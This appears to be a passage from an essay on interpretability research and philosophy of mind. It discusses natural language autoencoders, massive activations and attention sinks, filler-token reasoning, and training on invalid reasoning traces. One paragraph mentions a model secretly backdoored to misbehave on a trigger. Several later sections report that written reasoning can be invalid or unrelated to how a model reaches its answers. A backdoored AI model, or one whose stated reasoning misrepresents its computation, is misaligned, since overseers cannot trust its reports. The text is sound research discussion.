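A more recent method uses a language model to write the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models together. The first receives the activations at a single point in a text and describes them in English. The second receives only that description and tries to reconstruct the activations. Training rewards the first model more when the reconstruction is more accurate. In three of Anthropic's Claude models, the reconstructions captured between 60 and 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

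Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested one description with a rhyme. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to continue "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the descriptions of its activations at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit", which suggested that the model had already planned its next rhyme. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, converted the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. About half the time, the next line then ended in "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit". The description had evidently captured something that influenced the rhyme. But when they replaced the activations entirely with those reconstructed from the edited description, the rhyme didn't change.

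Many descriptions contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description mentioned a source that didn't appear in the text. Statements were more reliable when they were about general themes rather than details, and when they recurred at several points in the text. Removing a true statement harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one. But as the reconstructions improved during training, the rate of false statements stayed roughly the same.

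Šekrst and Geld think this follows from how the method works. A description only has to identify the activations well enough for the second model to reconstruct them, without explaining what they do. Similarly, a cloakroom ticket with the number 47 lets the attendant find the right coat without describing it. Two models trained together might therefore come to use "rabbit" for a state that has little to do with rabbits. The rhyme experiment makes that unlikely in this case, but each description would need a similar test.

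The descriptions are readable partly because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the models to keep them that way. Before the main training, they trained both models on another Claude model's summaries of what a language model might be thinking about as it read a text. A penalty then kept the descriptions close to the style of those summaries. In some early runs without this initial training, the descriptions turned into gibberish while the reconstructions kept improving, so good reconstruction doesn't require words that a person can understand.

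The post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how much the starting point matters. A description is implausible if, for instance, it says that a baking recipe is about dogs. In models that started with implausible descriptions, training raised plausibility only from 0.08 to 0.7 percent. In models that started with plausible ones, plausibility fell from 21 to 7.6 percent. It isn't clear whether larger models would behave the same way, but the result is what we would expect if training rewards useful codes whether or not they are true.

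When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded the descriptions, reordered them or translated them into French, the reconstructions became only slightly worse. So the second model relies mostly on what the words mean rather than on a hidden code in the exact wording, which counts in the method's favor.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suggest that some information in a model may be "unverbalizable". Their example is a model secretly trained to misbehave when it encounters a certain trigger. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even though researchers can detect it by other means. But the trigger could be a single unusual word, so people may be able to name something that the model can't put into words.

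## Constant activations and filler tokens in language models

The states in the earlier cases were often hard to describe, but they varied with the input. A state that never varies can't distinguish one input from another, so it is harder to fit into the view that every computational state stands for something. Large language models contain a few activations that are nearly constant. Some models can also solve problems by writing a row of meaningless dots before the answer, which looks like another way of computing without meaning.

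### A few activations that hardly vary

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a few very large activations, called massive activations, in the middle layers of LLaMA2-7B. For a short sentence, one of these layers produces about 40,000 activations with a median size of about 0.2, but up to four are in the hundreds or thousands, and the largest is around 2,600. Massive activations always occupy the same two places in a token's list of activations, and only the first token and the first full stop or line break have them. In the larger LLaMA2-13B, only the first token does.

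Across 100 long texts, the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141, about 6 percent of the average. In LLaMA2-13B, the variation was about 1 percent. Sun and colleagues tested whether the models depend on these activations by changing them in the layer where they first appear and running the rest of the model as usual.

| Massive activations | Perplexity, 7B | Accuracy, 7B | Perplexity, 13B | Accuracy, 13B |
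|---|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The accuracy is an average over five question-answering tests, on which guessing would score about 40 percent. Setting a few massive activations to zero therefore left the models useless, although zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm. Setting the massive activations to their average values made almost no difference. Sun and colleagues compare them to the bias b in y = Wx + b, a constant that a layer adds whatever its input.

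### How attention does nothing

The constants seem to help with a problem in the attention mechanism. A language model has many attention heads. For each token, a head gives a weight to that token and to every earlier one, and adds up values computed from those tokens in proportion to the weights. It usually calculates the weights from scores s with the softmax function:

weightⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

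An attention head's weights always add up to 1, so it can't give every token zero weight. Suppose a head detects apostrophes and the text has none. If two ordinary tokens have values of 6 and 8 and equal scores, the head still outputs 7. If there is also a first token with a value of 0 and a score 5 points higher than theirs, that token gets 98.7 percent of the weight, and the output falls to 0.09.

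In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) describe a head in Gemma 7B that works much like this. If the previous token was an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise, it attends to the first token, which has the smallest value. Researchers call a token that absorbs attention this way an attention sink. In the largest Llama 3.1 model, 78 percent of the 16,128 heads gave the first token at least 80 percent of their attention on average. In the smallest model, 46 percent did.

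Barbero and colleagues think so many heads do nothing because this limits how much attention mixes information between tokens, and too much mixing would make the tokens' activations alike. When they changed one word in a text, the change spread further through Gemma if they had removed its usual start token. In small models trained with a fixed start token, removing that token raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56. But models trained without a fixed start token used whichever token came first as the sink, and predicted text as well as models trained with one.

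*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks require softmax attention to form a sink, a token that receives nearly all the attention. In one such task, a model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a special trigger token and zero at every other position. If the model spread its attention over ordinary tokens at the other positions, it could output zero there only by giving those tokens values near zero, and then it couldn't compute their average at the trigger. A model with one attention layer therefore has to put nearly all its attention on the first token at every position except the trigger. If ReLU replaces softmax, the attention weights no longer have to add up to 1, and the model can do the task without a sink.

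Massive activations make the first token easy for attention heads to find. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, point out that most models rescale a token's activations to a standard size before each attention layer. If two of the activations are in the thousands, rescaling makes the others negligible, so the attention layer receives almost the same input whatever the first token is. In the seven models they tested, more than 98 percent of the vocabulary produced massive activations in first position, but rarely did so later in a text.

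Models can work without this arrangement. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues changed how a model rescales its activations, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 92, but the share of attention that formed sinks hardly changed. When they gave each attention head a gate that could turn down its output, the sinks nearly disappeared too. Neither change made the model worse at predicting text.

An attention sink doesn't always mean that a head is doing nothing. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found two kinds of sink in image models. Some had values close to zero, while others had values of ordinary size, which the head added to many positions at once. Both kinds look the same on an attention map. In a small model they trained to copy one token's information to all positions, a sink of the second kind carried information about the input, so it wasn't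 a constant.

### Does a constant stand for anything?

By Harding's three tests, the massive activations at the first token don't represent anything about the text. They carry almost no information about it, since they are nearly the same for every text. Replacing them with their average removes even that information, and the model works just as well. They also can't misrepresent the text. Setting them to zero breaks the model, but it doesn't give the model false information about the text.

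The result depends on which variable we test, though. In LLaMA2-13B, activation number 2,100 is huge and nearly constant at the first token but small at the rest, so it marks which token comes first. Later heads seem to use this marker to find their sink, and an experimenter could make it wrong by giving a word in the middle of a text the same huge value. Described this way, the activation is a good candidate for representation, and its content can be stated briefly. Setting the activation to zero removed both the marker and the constant, so the models' collapse doesn't show which of them mattered.

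The values that attention heads take from the sink are a better example of a constant without content. Sun and colleagues found that the tokens with massive activations in LLaMA2-7B contributed nearly the same list of numbers to an attention layer's output at every position, and that this list was very similar across texts.

One could reply that such constants are supporting machinery rather than computational states. A computer needs its power supply, but the supply's steady 5 volts are not a step in any calculation. This reply has some support, because the redesigned models work equally well without massive activations. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proposes that massive activations also help keep training stable, by limiting the unusually large corrections that training would otherwise send through the sink. But a part can compute something even if another design does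 without it. The carry lever is part of the computation in adding machines that have one, even though a machine that looked up every sum in a table would not need it.

A constant can also be an operand, one of the numbers that a calculation works on. Suppose a circuit converts Celsius to Fahrenheit using F = 1.8C + 32 and keeps the 32 in a memory cell. If we set the cell to zero, every answer is wrong, and if we set it to its average, which is 32, nothing changes. The massive activations gave the same pattern of results. But unlike the supply voltage, the 32 is a term in the sum.

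Small changes help distinguish an operand from a power supply. In a program that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, raising the 32 to 33 makes every answer one degree higher, whereas raising the supply from 5 to 5.1 volts changes no answer. The size of the massive activations is more like the supply voltage, because rescaling removes most of its effect. In one of Sun, Canziani and colleagues' training runs, the largest activation grew to more than 12,000, about three times its usual size, but the model didn't predict better or form more sinks. The value that an attention head takes from the sink is more like the 32, because the head adds it to its output in proportion to the attention weight on the sink. When Fesser and colleagues gave a do-nothing sink in an image model an ordinary value, the model's later activations changed considerably.

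A defender of the semantic view could say that the 32 has content because it stands for a number, as Egan would say, or for the temperature at which water freezes. Similarly, a sink's value might stand for "add nothing". This is less natural than saying that a loop counter stands for the number of steps so far, because the counter at least changes during a run. Also, if an activation has content simply because it is a number in a calculation, then every hidden unit has content, and the semantic view excludes hardly anything that the mechanistic view accepts.

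### Answering after a row of dots

Language models usually solve hard problems better if they first write out their reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought. The meaning of the written steps might help, but so might the extra computation, since the model runs again for every token it writes. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) separated these explanations by replacing the steps with meaningless filler tokens, in this case dots.

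For their main task, Pfau and colleagues trained small models with 34 million parameters to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. For 01, 10, 73 and 27, the answer is yes. The first digits of 10, 73 and 27 add up to 10, as do the last digits, and dropping the carries leaves zero in both places. The models' lists had three-digit numbers. With six numbers in a list, models could learn the task with or without dots. With twelve, models that wrote dots first got every answer right, while those that answered immediately scored 66 percent, close to guessing, despite training five times as long.

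The dots can help because each one gives the network another position with its own activations. At one dot, a layer could add 10 and 73 to get 83, and the next layer could check whether the list contains 27, which would complete the triple. Other dots could check the other pairs at the same time. To test whether the dots' activations were useful, Pfau and colleagues froze a trained model and retrained only its last attention layer to answer using fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98 percent with 60 percent of the dots. A model trained on problems easy enough to solve without dots needed at most 2 percent of its dots.

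The models learned to use dots only when half of their training examples showed the sums of pairs written out. Models that trained on dots alone scored about 71 percent on lists of 14 numbers, no better than answering immediately. In eight of nine runs, training on written steps that depended on earlier steps didn't help either. A written result goes back into the network's first layer, so later steps can build on it, but a dot feeds back no result. Dots therefore suit problems whose parts a network can work on simultaneously.

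Pfau and colleagues noted that commercial models of the time, such as GPT-3.5, gained nothing from dots. Some newer models do benefit, without any special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked DeepSeek V3 questions such as what 93 plus Mozart's age at death is. With dots or another simple filler between the question and the answer, its accuracy rose from 54 to 72 percent on these questions and from 31 to 61 percent on small systems of equations. Counting or reciting the alphabet worked about as well as dots, but scrambled numbers or letters helped less.

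Brauer and colleagues then looked for the intermediate results at the dots by passing the activations there through the weights the model normally uses to choose its next word. For questions that added two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the first number tended to appear at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were usually there but the sum was missing.

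To test whether the model used these states, the researchers replaced the activations at the dots in one question with those from another question, which added the same number to a different fact. If the first question is about Mozart, who died at 35, and the other is about someone who died at 52, the copied activations should push the answer from 128 towards 145. On average, the other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13 percent of cases. In the task with two facts, copying the activations at only the 12 positions where the first number tended to appear had 93 percent of the effect of copying them at all the dots.

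The dots mean nothing, like the blank paper on which someone does a sum, but the activations at their positions can have ordinary contents, such as "35". These activations carry information, affect the answer as that information should, and lead to a wrong answer when they hold the wrong number. However, Brauer and colleagues deliberately chose tasks whose intermediate results have names, and their method translates activations into words. It would probably miss any states the model used that have no matching word.

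### Training on reasoning about the wrong problem

Readable text can also have a different role from the one its words suggest. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a log of the squares that a standard search algorithm had examined, and the path. For some models, they paired each maze with an accurate log of a search through a different maze.

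On new mazes of the same kind, the models trained on swapped logs did slightly better than those trained on the right ones, finding a valid path 83.3 percent of the time compared with 79.9 percent. Models trained on paths alone found one 10 percent of the time. On cave-like mazes, the difference between swapped and right logs was much larger, at 89.1 percent against 56.2 percent. The models trained on swapped logs wrote their own logs before giving these paths, and none of those logs was a valid search of the maze.

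As Valmeekam and colleagues swapped a larger share of the logs, accuracy fell and then recovered. They suggest that consistency matters more than correctness. A person can easily read a swapped log, because each line names a square and records what the search did there. But the log describes a different maze, so its ordinary meaning can't explain how the model finds its path.

A model trained on correct logs isn't necessarily easier to interpret. Valmeekam and colleagues trained one model further, rewarding correct paths regardless of the logs. Its accuracy on cave-like mazes rose from 56.2 to 89.1 percent, but the share of its correct paths with a valid log fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent.

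The same experiment with school mathematics shows a limit to what irrelevant text can do. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) used artificial word problems in which a program can check every step. Models trained on solutions to other problems still answered 82 percent of familiar problems correctly, but most of the problems they got right were short. They scored about 20 percent on problems with 15 steps and about 17 percent on longer ones, close to the 15 percent that a model would get by always answering zero. Models trained on correct solutions scored 98.8 percent on problems with 15 steps and 58 percent on problems with 23. So the meaning of the written steps seems to matter more when a problem needs many of them.

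Even so, 31.6 percent of this second group's correct answers to the hardest problems came with an invalid solution. More than half of those solutions had no errors in form or arithmetic, so they would look fine to a reader who didn't check them against the problem. Puduppully and colleagues point out that a model that gives an invalid solution may still have done useful reasoning internally.

Experiments with larger, pretrained models are harder to interpret. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reports that models trained only on incorrect reasoning gained 94.7 percent as much in mathematics as models trained on correct reasoning. *Shape of Thought* (2025) also found improvements from training on solutions with wrong final answers. But one slip near the end of a long solution can make its answer wrong, so most of what these models learned from may have been sound. *EntroCoT* (2026),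 by contrast, reports that training on solutions with right answers but wrong steps made models worse.

Written steps sometimes match what happens inside a model. Brauer and colleagues found that when DeepSeek V3 wrote out its steps for solving a system of equations, each intermediate result appeared in its activations just before the model wrote it down.
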